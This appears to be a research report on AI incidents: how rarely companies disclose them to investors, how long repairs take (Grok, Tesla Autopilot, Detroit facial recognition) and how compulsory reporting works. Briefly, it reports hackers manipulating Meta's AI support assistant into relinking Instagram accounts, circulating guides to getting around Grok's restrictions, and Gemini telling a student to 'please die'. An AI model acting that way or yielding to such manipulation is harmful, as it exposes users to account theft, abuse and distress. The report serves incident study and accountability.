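Allmendinger's team drew 9,001 incidents from the three databases, dated between January 2016 and early September 2026. They also collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had developed or deployed the systems involved. Of the incidents, 2,230 involved at least one company registered with the SEC, and 1,901 of those had suitable filings before and after the incident.

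Companies can't name an incident in a warning written before it happens, so the team compared types of harm. A language model assigned each incident to one of 24 risk types that MIT researchers had compiled, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. It also labeled every passage about AI harm in the companies' Risk Factors sections with one or more of these types. Its labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages.

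Two incidents from November 2024 involving Google's parent company, Alphabet, illustrate the method. In one, a student asked the chatbot Gemini for help and it told the student to "please die". Alphabet's annual report from January 2024 and the next one both listed "harmful content" among the risks of its AI, so the team classed the incident as covered. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Neither annual report mentioned that type of harm, so the team classed the incident as missed.

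| Outcome | Company had warned of this type of risk before the incident | Next filing contained the warning, or the company reported the incident | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

"Covered" does not mean that Alphabet told investors about the student. In its next annual report, Alphabet changed its list of AI risks only by adding "violation of rights of publicity", which is unrelated to Gemini's message.

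An "eventually disclosed" company may have added its new warning for some reason other than the incident. In August 2023, a glitch caused Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, to post an unintelligible image to users' feeds. Snap had named no AI harm in its annual report that February, but warned in its October quarterly report that its AI products might "fail to perform as intended". In the same passage, Snap mentioned that the UK's data protection regulator had just issued a preliminary enforcement notice about My AI. The notice seems a likelier reason for the new passage than the glitch.

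### Warnings that stay the same

Companies usually don't add anything relevant to their filings after an AI incident. Among the 845 covered incidents, the company left the relevant warning unchanged in 378 and made changes unrelated to that type of risk in 368. In another 66 it added something about the type of risk, in 23 it named the technology, product or harm involved, and in 10 it reported the incident itself. Companies also reported 23 incidents classed separately as "eventually disclosed", which brings the total reported to 33. Even if we add the 23 incidents where the company named only the technology, product or harm, investors could read about something recognisable in only about 3% of all 1,901 incidents.

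In April 2026, hackers took over Instagram accounts, including that of the former Obama White House, by getting Meta's AI support assistant to link the accounts to new email addresses. Meta had written in January that its AI initiatives "may introduce additional risks and vulnerabilities". In its quarterly report of 30 April, it changed "may introduce" to "have introduced". Readers who noticed this change could not have learned from it that anyone had lost an account.

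Describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened can mislead investors. Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had done this with the misuse of its users' data. A federal appeals court has also let investors pursue such claims against the company, though other courts apply the principle more narrowly and the Supreme Court has not settled it. But private investors can't sue over a pure omission under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, although the SEC can still act. A cautious lawyer might therefore think it safer to leave an incident out than to describe it badly.

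### Looking for the incident itself

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) asked the narrower question of whether an investor could identify the particular incident from the company's filings. They matched 307 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) from 2019 to 2026 to 21 US-listed companies, then searched the 8-K, 10-K and 10-Q forms that the company filed in the 12 months after each incident.

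| What the filings contained | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident, described specifically enough to identify | 4 (1.3%) |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 (1.0%) |
| Only general language about the same technology or the same kind of harm | 278 (90.6%) |
| Nothing related | 22 (7.2%) |

The general language covered both the technology and the kind of harm in only 84 of the 278 incidents. In the other 194, a company might have discussed chatbots without mentioning the harm its chatbot had caused.

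Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 incidents in the last two rows and found no missed disclosures. But a sample of 40 can't rule out a miss rate of about 7%, which would mean about 20 more disclosures. In that case, the true share of incidents that investors could read about might be closer to 9% than to 2%. The row for legal consequences is also uncertain, because a second coder disagreed with the classification of all three incidents. After review, the one involving General Motors' OnStar Smart Driver moved to the first row.

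The seven incidents in the first two rows mostly had large costs or legal consequences. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for winding down a business that used an algorithm to help buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment after suspending its Cruise robotaxis. The others surfaced mainly through lawsuits and investigations. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or harmful content led to an identifiable disclosure, nor did any of the 57 involving generative AI errors.

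Severity might also affect disclosure, but seven cases are too few to tell. Companies disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents (4.8%) and four of the 215 limited ones (1.9%). With a sample this size, a difference would be reliably detectable only if companies disclosed about 13% or more of severe incidents.

The 1.3% here is close to the 1.7% in *Whose Risks Count?*, but the figures are not fully independent because both studies draw on AIID. The studies also looked for disclosures over different periods after each incident. Only three of the seven disclosures that Chincholikar and Chawla found appeared within six months. Allmendinger's team checked only the next regular filing and event-driven filings up to 90 days after the date in the database, so they may have missed some later reports.

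### Which harms appear in the filings

Companies are much more likely to warn investors about some kinds of harm than others. *Whose Risks Count?* reports that companies disclosed the relevant type of risk in 67% of incidents in which a system malfunctioned, gave false information or came under attack. The figure was 2% for harms to society at large, such as disinformation, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. The filings did not mention the relevant type of risk for any of the 65 incidents that damaged the wider information environment.

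The team thinks companies disclose a harm in their filings when somebody can make them pay for it. The victim of a car crash can sue, but no individual has an obvious claim when a whole country's news gets worse. Online fraud fits this explanation. Companies failed to disclose this type of risk in 42% of online fraud incidents, and many involved deepfake scam advertisements on platforms such as Facebook. The victims bear the loss, while US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

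Even when companies disclose a risk, they often describe it only as a danger to themselves. The team found 383 disclosed incidents that involved the safety, failures or limits of AI systems. In 245 of these, the passages about the risk named only the company as the party that would suffer.

This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the team observed only what companies wrote and couldn't see what incidents cost them. A harm missing from the filings may have cost the company nothing, or the company may have left the cost out.

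The size of the contrast also depends on how finely the risks are sorted. With the 24 types, 98% of incidents involving harms to society have no matching warning, compared with 33% of system failures. With only seven broad categories, the shares would be 58% and 33%, and if a warning about any AI harm counted as a match, they would be 33% and 20%. There is a good reason to use the finer list, since under the seven categories a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would count as a warning about damage to public debate. Harms to society have the higher share at every level, but the 98% doesn't mean that these companies wrote nothing about AI.

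The 67% for system failures is probably too high, because it includes very general warnings. Two language models reread 94 covered incidents, and both classified most of the warnings as describing the harm that had occurred. But one classified the description as only general in 43 of the 94. For example, Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a warning about Bing Chat's hallucinations. Tesla was more specific, telling investors in February 2021 that its vehicles had already been in accidents causing death or injury and that it expected more.

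### Developers, deployers and the effect of ChatGPT

Companies that had only developed the system had warned of the relevant risk before 58% of incidents, compared with 38% for companies that had both developed and deployed it and 24% for those that had only deployed it. Allmendinger's team suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products. Such warnings may not cover problems specific to AI, such as a supplier changing a model without telling its customers.

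Part of this gap may arise because different companies tend to play different roles. Eight companies account for 87% of disclosed incidents. They had warned in advance in 54% of their incidents, compared with 17% for the other 137 companies. Among the eight, the rate ranges from 41% at Meta to 93% at Tesla. Comparing roles within the same company would help separate differences between roles from differences between companies, but the team report that kind of comparison only for types of harm.

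Chincholikar and Chawla found no identifiable disclosure in any of the 58 incidents in which the company was only the developer. All seven disclosures came from companies that had deployed the system. This does not contradict the finding on risk warnings, because warning of a risk is different from reporting an incident. With only seven disclosures in total, the developers would also have none by chance almost one time in four.

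The share of missed incidents fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. It fell because the number of disclosed incidents grew from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70, while the number of missed incidents stayed between about 25 and 35 a quarter.

Most of that growth came from new general warnings. At the end of 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 13% of the companies had mentioned any AI harm in their risk factors, but 57% did by the third quarter of 2026. Companies began to warn of a new type of risk on 972 occasions. More than a quarter of these were in the first three months of 2024, and only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. Companies therefore seem to have responded more to general alarm about AI than to their own failures.

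Companies now warn investors about AI risks more often, but Chincholikar and Chawla found no increase in reports of actual incidents over the years they studied. The new warnings are often of limited use. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analysed more than 30,000 annual reports and found that over 43% of companies now mention AI risks, many in vague, standard wording.

### When an incident is too small to report

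Both studies accept that a company has no duty to report an incident that is immaterial to its investors, and neither accuses anyone of breaking the law. Chincholikar and Chawla call the unreported incidents a "disclosure shadow", but stress that the term is descriptive and that some of the incidents may have had no financial or legal consequences. For a company with Alphabet's revenue, one misleading picture in its search results is negligible.

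The reply is a good defence against a charge of concealment, but it also shows why filings are a poor record of harm. A larger company can hurt more people before a reasonable investor needs to know. In December 2018, an automated machine in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital, one in critical condition. Amazon named no AI harm in its annual reports from before and after the accident. It had warned of the relevant type of risk for only eight of its 150 incidents, and Apple for 12 of its 72.

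*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes a dedicated item for AI incidents on Form 8-K, modeled on a 2023 rule that requires companies to report material cyberattacks within four days. Companies would probably then disclose more incidents like Zillow's, and sooner. But the proposal keeps the materiality test, so Amazon could still have decided that the warehouse accident was too small to report. Allmendinger's team suggest that public authorities could instead impose fines large enough to make such harms material.

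### Companies outside the system

Of the 9,001 incidents in *Whose Risks Count?*, 6,771 (75%) involved no company registered with the SEC. Many were scams or other deliberate misuse by unidentified people. Such misuse makes up 43% of all the incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 that could be compared with filings. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the 1,901, so the results mostly describe how a few very large companies report to their investors.

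Private AI developers were missing too. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Strauss and colleagues propose reversing the 2012 changes that let large private companies avoid public reporting.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was also outside the study, but in October 2026 it published a prospectus for selling shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages deal with risks. Anthropic warns that AI could "concentrate power and wealth", a harm that other companies' filings almost never mention. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) objects that the prospectus contains little about the risks to people other than investors.

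Such a long list of risks would also make a company look good in a study that matches incidents to warnings by type. If Anthropic repeats the list in its annual reports, researchers using this method could count almost any later failure of its models as covered, even if the company never told investors about the failure itself.

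## How long does it take to put a failure right?

Nobody appears to have published a study of repair times across a public AI incident database. Researchers have counted responses and sorted them by type, but *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, for example, gives the same label to a repair that took a day and one that took three years.

The closest measurement comes from one company, Microsoft. Chen and colleagues used its incident log to compare how long engineers took to bring faults in generative AI services under control. High-severity incidents generally took longer than medium-severity ones, perhaps because they need more investigation. Low-severity incidents took longest because engineers often left them open. Engineers were quicker when they had a troubleshooting guide, and when an automatic monitor rather than a person had raised the alarm.

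Chen and colleagues conclude that monitors and guides can shorten repairs considerably. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because faults that a monitor can detect may also be easier to fix. In one of their examples the cause was an expired secret key, which an engineer can replace. A chatbot that gives harmful advice is rarely so easy to fix.

### Five clocks and the dates they need

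"Repair time" can mean at least five different periods. One runs from the first harm to its discovery. The other four start at discovery and can overlap.

| Clock | Where a researcher can find the date |
|---|---|
| First harm to discovery | AIID gives an incident date but has no field for discovery |
| Discovery to acknowledgement | The organisation's statement, if editors have linked it |
| Discovery to containment | Company statements, regulators' files, sometimes an editor's note |
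| Discovery to correction | Recall filings, new policies, audits |
| Discovery to compensation | Settlements and court records |

A failure can be contained long before it is corrected. When OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, for instance, it stopped the processing that the regulator objected to before it had fixed anything. The measured time also depends on whose discovery of the failure it is counted from. If a company knew of a fault for a year before a journalist exposed it, counting from the article makes the company look a year faster than it was.

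Even the first harm can be hard to date. For some incidents, the AI Incident Database (AIID) has only the date of a lawsuit or an article, so the measured time may start only when the press noticed the failure. Dates in the OECD's monitor, AIM, can be later still. Its entry *Canadian Watchdog Finds X's Grok AI Tool Violated Privacy Laws* (2026) is dated 11 June 2026, when the Canadian regulator published its findings, although people had made the images at issue the previous winter.

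The publication dates of the linked articles only narrow down when each step happened. An article from 15 January reporting that a company has restricted its product shows that the company announced the restriction by then. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that articles about an incident often appear months or even years after it. Paeth and colleagues consider some uncertainty in incident records unavoidable. Editors could record this uncertainty by giving the earliest and latest possible dates for each step.

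Laws in the United States and the United Kingdom give platforms 48 hours to remove AI-generated intimate images made without consent, while EU law sets no fixed deadline, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026). Such a deadline covers only the removal of each image, so a platform could meet it every time while its own software kept producing new ones.

### Grok's sexualised images

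Grok is a chatbot developed by xAI, a sister company of the social network X. People can use it through a feature inside X, by tagging the @Grok account in a public thread, or through a separate app and website. In December 2025, users began using Grok to turn ordinary photos of women and children into sexualised images on a huge scale.

*Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) gives the most detailed chronology, based partly on the companies' written answers. PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, published its steps as it took them, and *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) covers the American lawsuits.

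| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 23–24 December 2025 | xAI | Added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other users' pictures |
| 28 December | X and xAI | Began investigating, by their own account |
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom | Gave X until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Opened a formal investigation into X |
| By 15 January | X | Said it had stopped people from using the Grok account to create intimate images |
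| 15 January | Canada's privacy commissioner | Opened complaints against X and xAI |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened an investigation |
| 3 February | UK Information Commissioner's Office | Opened an investigation into X and xAI |
| 11 June | Canada's privacy commissioner | Found that both companies had broken the law and that the matter was unresolved |
| 14 October | Ofcom | Narrowed its investigation |
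| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon | Sued X and related companies |

Discovery came four or five days after the new button appeared, but the first harmful image may have been made long before the button, because users had been able to ask the @Grok account to edit images since about April 2025.

It can be hard to date a company's acknowledgement of a failure. On 28 December the @Grok account posted an apology for an image of two young girls in sexualised attire. The account normally publishes the chatbot's replies to users, so the apology may not have come from anyone at xAI.

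The best evidence of containment comes from AI Forensics, a non-profit organisation whose figures the Canadian commissioner cites. In AI Forensics' sample of images that Grok generated from 25 December to 1 January, over half contained people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January the share had fallen to close to 10%, though these figures measure clothing and can't show whether the people depicted had consented. A researcher would probably date containment to 15 January, 18 days after the companies say they became aware of the problem.

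The January restrictions on Grok did not fully fix the problem. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that *WIRED* had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website. Guides to getting around the restrictions were also circulating publicly. Some of the images may have dated from before the restrictions, in which case xAI had failed to remove old material, which is a different failure from letting users make more.

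The website also shows why one repair can leave much of a failure in place. X's January announcement concerned the Grok account on its social network, but the "Edit Image" button sent people to the separate website. Ofcom explained in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there because of the way British law covers chatbots.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, which could examine both companies, recognised that they had introduced several layers of safeguards but found that they had not shown that these worked well enough. It therefore classed the matter as unresolved, 165 days after the companies had begun their own investigation. This finding is weaker than a failed test would be, because safeguards may work even if nobody has yet shown that they do.

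The companies investigated over Grok's sexualized deepfakes disagreed with the commissioner's conclusions but promised quarterly reports and independent audits until the problem is fully resolved, according to *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026). Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* reports that the commissioner had also recommended suspending the tool but has no power to order it.

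Ofcom announced in February that it would test X and Grok using its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert. The October update in Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says that Ofcom had noticed some accounts without age checks could reach pornography on X, and that the company changed this immediately. That fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had led to the investigation. After nine months, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision on the central question of illegal images.

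The companies and their critics disagree about what needed fixing, and therefore about when to start measuring the time taken to fix it. SpaceXSI, the SpaceX subsidiary responsible for AI, told Rankin that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. On that view, the failure began with the misuse in December. Virginia's attorney general alleges that the companies deliberately removed standard safeguards to attract users, which would mean the failure began at the design stage.

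Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that EU law requires X to assess the risks of its services every year, but none of its three published reports assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle still treated the Commission's investigation as undecided.

The people in the pictures were also still waiting for compensation. SpaceX estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its share sale, according to Clubic, but that was only an estimate of what claims might cost.

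### Tesla Autopilot

Autopilot controls a Tesla's speed and steering, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, began an investigation after Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency vehicles stopped on the road. Judging by the case numbers, the preliminary stage began in 2021 and the fuller engineering analysis in 2022. In the second stage, the agency analysed crashes, tested vehicles and studied how drivers behaved, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Hope (2024) reported in *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* that the investigation covered at least 13 fatal crashes.

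A company can start a correction without fully accepting that anything was wrong. NHTSA began presenting its concerns about Autopilot to Tesla on 16 October 2023, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). Tesla filed a recall 57 days later, on 12 December. It conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", but Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) notes that Tesla disagreed with the regulator's findings in the same filing.

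The remedy was a software update that Tesla could send to cars remotely. By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled vehicles (98.8%) had received it, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few AI incidents have such good public data on how widely a repair has been installed, but the figure doesn't show whether the update made the cars safer.

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed its original investigation because Tesla had issued the recall, and on the same day it opened a new one into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* records both steps. A database that treated the closure as the end of the matter would therefore list the failure as fixed while NHTSA was still investigating the remedy.

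PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) describes the agency's two main reasons for concern. At least 20 crashes had involved cars that already had the update. When NHTSA's testers covered the camera inside the car, they also found no difference between the updated and older software in how driver warnings began.

The second reason is stronger, though it concerns a single condition. Twenty crashes among two million cars aren't enough to show that the update failed, because even a good driver-assistance system will be involved in some crashes. Showing that would require comparing crash rates before and after the update, for similar amounts of driving on similar roads. It is unclear whether NHTSA has since reached a conclusion.

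Tesla announced a correction eight weeks after the first meeting and more than two years after the investigation began. People had already died in crashes by then. Neither period includes the time needed to establish whether the correction worked.

### Facial recognition in Detroit

Detroit police ran facial recognition on security video of a 2018 shop theft, got a wrong match, and arrested Robert Williams in 2020. The city had no policy on the technology when police used it, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, represented Williams, but the police department gave a similar account. In a statement in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), it acknowledged that officers had only general policies to guide them at the time of the arrest.

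The police made the first correction themselves after the incident, by writing a policy on facial recognition that required three independent approvals. Metro Times reports that the newer rules allowed officers to treat a match only as a tip, and no longer as the sole basis for an arrest.

Metro Times reports that Detroit police arrested two more people after faulty matches even under the newer rules. One of those arrests may have come before the rules, since a list of lawsuits by the ACLU of Maryland gives one of the two cases a number from 2020. The other suit dates from 2023. The ACLU of Maryland also says that in most known cases of this kind across the country, police had been warned not to rely on the match alone and arrested an innocent person anyway.

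Williams sued in 2021. Evidence that the lawsuit forced the police to hand over exposed widespread failures in how they used the technology and trained detectives, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*. The two sides settled on 28 June 2024. The city agreed to change its rules again and to pay Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*).

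The new rules address a weakness in the earlier ones. Officers who may not arrest someone on a match alone can still put the person's photo in a line-up and treat a witness's choice as the missing evidence. But the software picks people who resemble the suspect, so a witness may well choose the same wrong person. Bloomberg Law's *Facial Recognition Use Limited by Detroit Cops Due to Settlement* (2024) reports that officers may no longer make an arrest based only on a line-up held directly after a facial recognition search, or assemble a line-up when the software's lead is all they have.

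Detroit also agreed to train officers and audit past cases, according to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*. The audit could uncover wrongful arrests that nobody had connected to a faulty match. In those cases, the time from harm to discovery would end only when the audit found the error.

Compensation and the second correction came on the same day, more than four years after the arrest. It is too early to call that correction sufficient. Williams's lawyers describe the rules as the strongest in the country and the police chief expected them to become a national model, but both sides had negotiated the agreement and had reasons to praise it. According to Acker and O'Hara's (2024) case summary, *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a federal court can enforce the agreement until June 2028. Until then, somebody outside the police can at least act if officers break the rules.

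### Why an average of known repairs misleads

Each of the three cases could be recorded with very different repair times. Grok's could be 18 days or "unresolved after 165 days". Tesla's could be eight weeks or more than two years, and Detroit's depends on whether one counts the policy that failed or its replacement as the fix. A researcher should therefore record the date an organisation announced a fix separately from the date someone independent confirmed it, and reopen the case if the fix fails.

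Incidents with no reported fix have no repair time to average, but leaving them out tends to make repairs look faster than they are. Slow repairs are more likely than fast ones to be finished after coverage stops, and so to go unreported.

In an invented example of ten incidents, six are fixed after 1, 3, 10, 30, 90 and 400 days. The other four have no reported fix when press coverage ends, at days 5, 20, 60 and 200.

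The median time for the six known fixes is 20 days, halfway between 10 and 30. The mean is 89 days, but three-quarters of the total comes from the 400-day repair, and without it the mean would be 27. Both calculations leave out the other four incidents, for which we know only a minimum time without a reported fix. For example, the one last covered on day 200 had gone at least 200 days without one.

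The Kaplan-Meier estimate uses that information. Medical researchers developed such methods for studies in which some patients leave before the outcome is known. Each incident counts for as long as anyone is observing it. On every day with a fix, one calculates what share of the incidents still under observation remained unfixed, and multiplies the previous estimate by that share:

new share unfixed = previous share unfixed × (1 − fixes that day / incidents still under observation)

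| Day | Event | Incidents under observation just before | Calculation | Estimated share still unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix | 10 | 1 × 9/10 | 90% |
| 3 | Fix | 9 | 0.9 × 8/9 | 80% |
| 5 | Coverage ends | 8 | No change | 80% |
| 10 | Fix | 7 | 0.8 × 6/7 | 69% |
| 20 | Coverage ends | 6 | No change | 69% |
| 30 | Fix | 5 | 0.686 × 4/5 | 55% |
| 60 | Coverage ends | 4 | No change | 55% |
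| 90 | Fix | 3 | 0.549 × 2/3 | 37% |
| 200 | Coverage ends | 2 | No change | 37% |
| 400 | Fix | 1 | 0.366 × 0/1 | 0% |

When coverage of an incident ends, the estimated share of incidents still unfixed doesn't change, but the incident drops out of the group under observation. Each later fix then counts for more because it also represents incidents no longer followed. The estimated median is day 90, the first day on which the share still unfixed is 50% or less. This is four and a half times the median for the known fixes.

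The later steps rest on very few incidents. The final fall to 0% depends on the one incident still under observation at day 400, so it doesn't mean that every failure gets fixed within 400 days. With real data, a researcher should report the estimate with its range of uncertainty.

A more serious problem, which a larger sample would not solve, is that the method assumes incidents that drop out of the news are as likely to be fixed later as those reporters are still following. That is reasonable if coverage ends for unrelated reasons, such as an election that fills the news. But journalists may drop a story because a repair is imminent and nothing dramatic remains to report. They may also drop it because the company refuses to talk, and without coverage the company has less reason to repair anything.

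These possibilities give very different results in the invented example. If all four missing fixes came the day after coverage ended, half of the ten incidents would have been fixed by day 21, and only 20% would remain unfixed after day 90. If the four were never fixed, only half of the ten would have been fixed by day 90. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share still unfixed after day 90 is 37%. The press record is the same in both cases, so no calculation based on it alone can distinguish them.

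Researchers could avoid much of this by checking a sample of incidents at set times, say after 30, 90 and 365 days, whether or not they are still in the news. They could test the system where possible and otherwise ask the organisation, the regulator and the people harmed. Tesla's quarterly recall reports already follow a set schedule, though they give only the number of cars that have received the update.

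## What changes when reporting is compulsory?

A legal duty to report specifies who must tell the authorities about a failure and how soon, so the record no longer depends on whether a journalist took an interest. But the company still writes the report, the public may never see it, and the duties that now apply to AI developers don't cover most of the failures in the public databases.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) classes the AI Incident Database (AIID) and AIAAIC as citizen reporting, in which the public, journalists and watchdogs report what they know. It distinguishes this from mandatory reporting, which regulations require, and voluntary reporting, which an agency or professional group invites. It found that relying on voluntary reports in healthcare had left incidents out and produced data that researchers could not compare.

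### The American crash reporting order

The United States has required companies to report one kind of AI failure, crashes involving automated driving, since June 2021, when the road safety regulator, NHTSA, issued a standing order. The latest version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies only to companies that NHTSA names individually, currently 106 carmakers, suppliers of driving technology and operators of driverless fleets. Car owners and independent dealers do not have to report crashes under it.

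The order covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays alert. A company must report a crash if the outcome was serious enough and the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

| Outcome of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
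|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle has to be towed away, with none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
| Lesser property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000 or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only one involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

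The company doesn't have to decide whether its system caused the crash or whether an investor would care about it. The five days begin when the company has notice of the crash, and under the order, customer complaints, lawsuits and media reports count as notice even if nobody has verified them. A newspaper article can therefore start a legal deadline, whether or not an AIID editor adds it to the archive.

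NHTSA publishes the reports monthly as data files. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies may ask the agency to withhold three fields: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. Withholding the narrative is a serious loss because it contains the company's description of what the vehicle did. NHTSA also removes personal information and gives only the month and year of each crash.

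Compulsory reporting produces many more records than press coverage does. NHTSA's 2026 *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimate that companies will file about 9,100 first reports of crashes a year, though the agency calls part of that figure a high-end estimate. That annual figure is roughly five times the total number of incidents of all kinds that AIID has ever recorded.

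However, the order replaces AIID's bias towards crashes that make the news with a bias towards crashes involving cars that transmit data automatically. A manufacturer whose cars lack that technology may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. Companies also don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports alone. NHTSA warns against treating the reports as representative of all crashes.

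The files also contain little about responses. NHTSA's list of their contents covers the vehicle, the scene, the crash and any police investigation, but not what the company changed afterwards. Companies report repairs in separate recall filings, such as Tesla's for Autopilot.

The third amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, relaxed several requirements. Companies previously had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user. NHTSA explains that this limit forced companies to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, while the agency itself often didn't follow up until several days later. Most companies also contact the agency directly about especially noteworthy crashes.

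Consumer Reports criticised the decision to stop collecting reports of Level 2 crashes whose only serious outcome was that a vehicle needed towing. It argued that the government should strengthen the programme rather than scale it back. NHTSA received 14 comments on the order in 2026. Most supported the order but proposed changes, and NHTSA decided to keep it as it was. The current version runs until April 2028.

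A less noticed change makes a missing report harder to interpret. Companies used to have to file every month, even if they had nothing new to report. They now file only when they have something to report, so silence may mean that there was no reportable crash or that the company broke the rules. The press record is ambiguous in a similar way, but silence is somewhat more informative here because companies face penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

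### Cruise's incomplete reports

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise reported the crash on time but left out the dragging. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a 2024 press release from the US Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, Cruise employees held a video call with NHTSA the morning after the crash and gave a spoken summary that did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. That afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging.

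NHTSA could see that the report was incomplete because Cruise had sent it the full video on the same day. Even so, Cruise left out the dragging again in the ten-day update that the rules then required. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the company first described it in a report on 3 November, 32 days after the crash. NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known about the dragging when filing both earlier reports.

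By then, other responses were under way. California regulators said Cruise's cars were a danger to the public, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the company's licence to carry passengers without a driver. Cruise suspended driverless operations nationwide. A month after the crash, it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, as Fortune (2024) reported.

The penalties for the reports themselves came about a year later. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to submit a plan for complying with the reporting order. It also had to report regularly on its mileage and software updates, which the standing order does not require. In November, it accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charge if Cruise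 met their conditions for three years.

The fines were small compared with the $478 million restructuring adjustment that General Motors reported after suspending the robotaxis. The legal consequences also included a review of earlier crash reports, in which Cruise added missing details to four of them. The employees it identified as responsible no longer work there.

A researcher who had only Cruise's first two reports would have recorded a crash that another driver started and in which the driverless car braked and stopped. The duty to report did not guarantee an accurate account, but it gave NHTSA a dated statement to compare with the video and grounds to punish the company for the difference. Companies rarely face such a comparison or punishment when they leave an awkward fact out of a press statement.

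### Current duties on AI developers

The US has no equivalent of the crash order for AI systems in general. The closest laws apply to developers of the most powerful models, and the EU also has rules for systems it classes as high-risk.

| Measure | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 |
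| New York's RAISE Act | The same kind of incident as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The office's annual reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | A "serious incident" | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The national market surveillance authority | No automatic publication |
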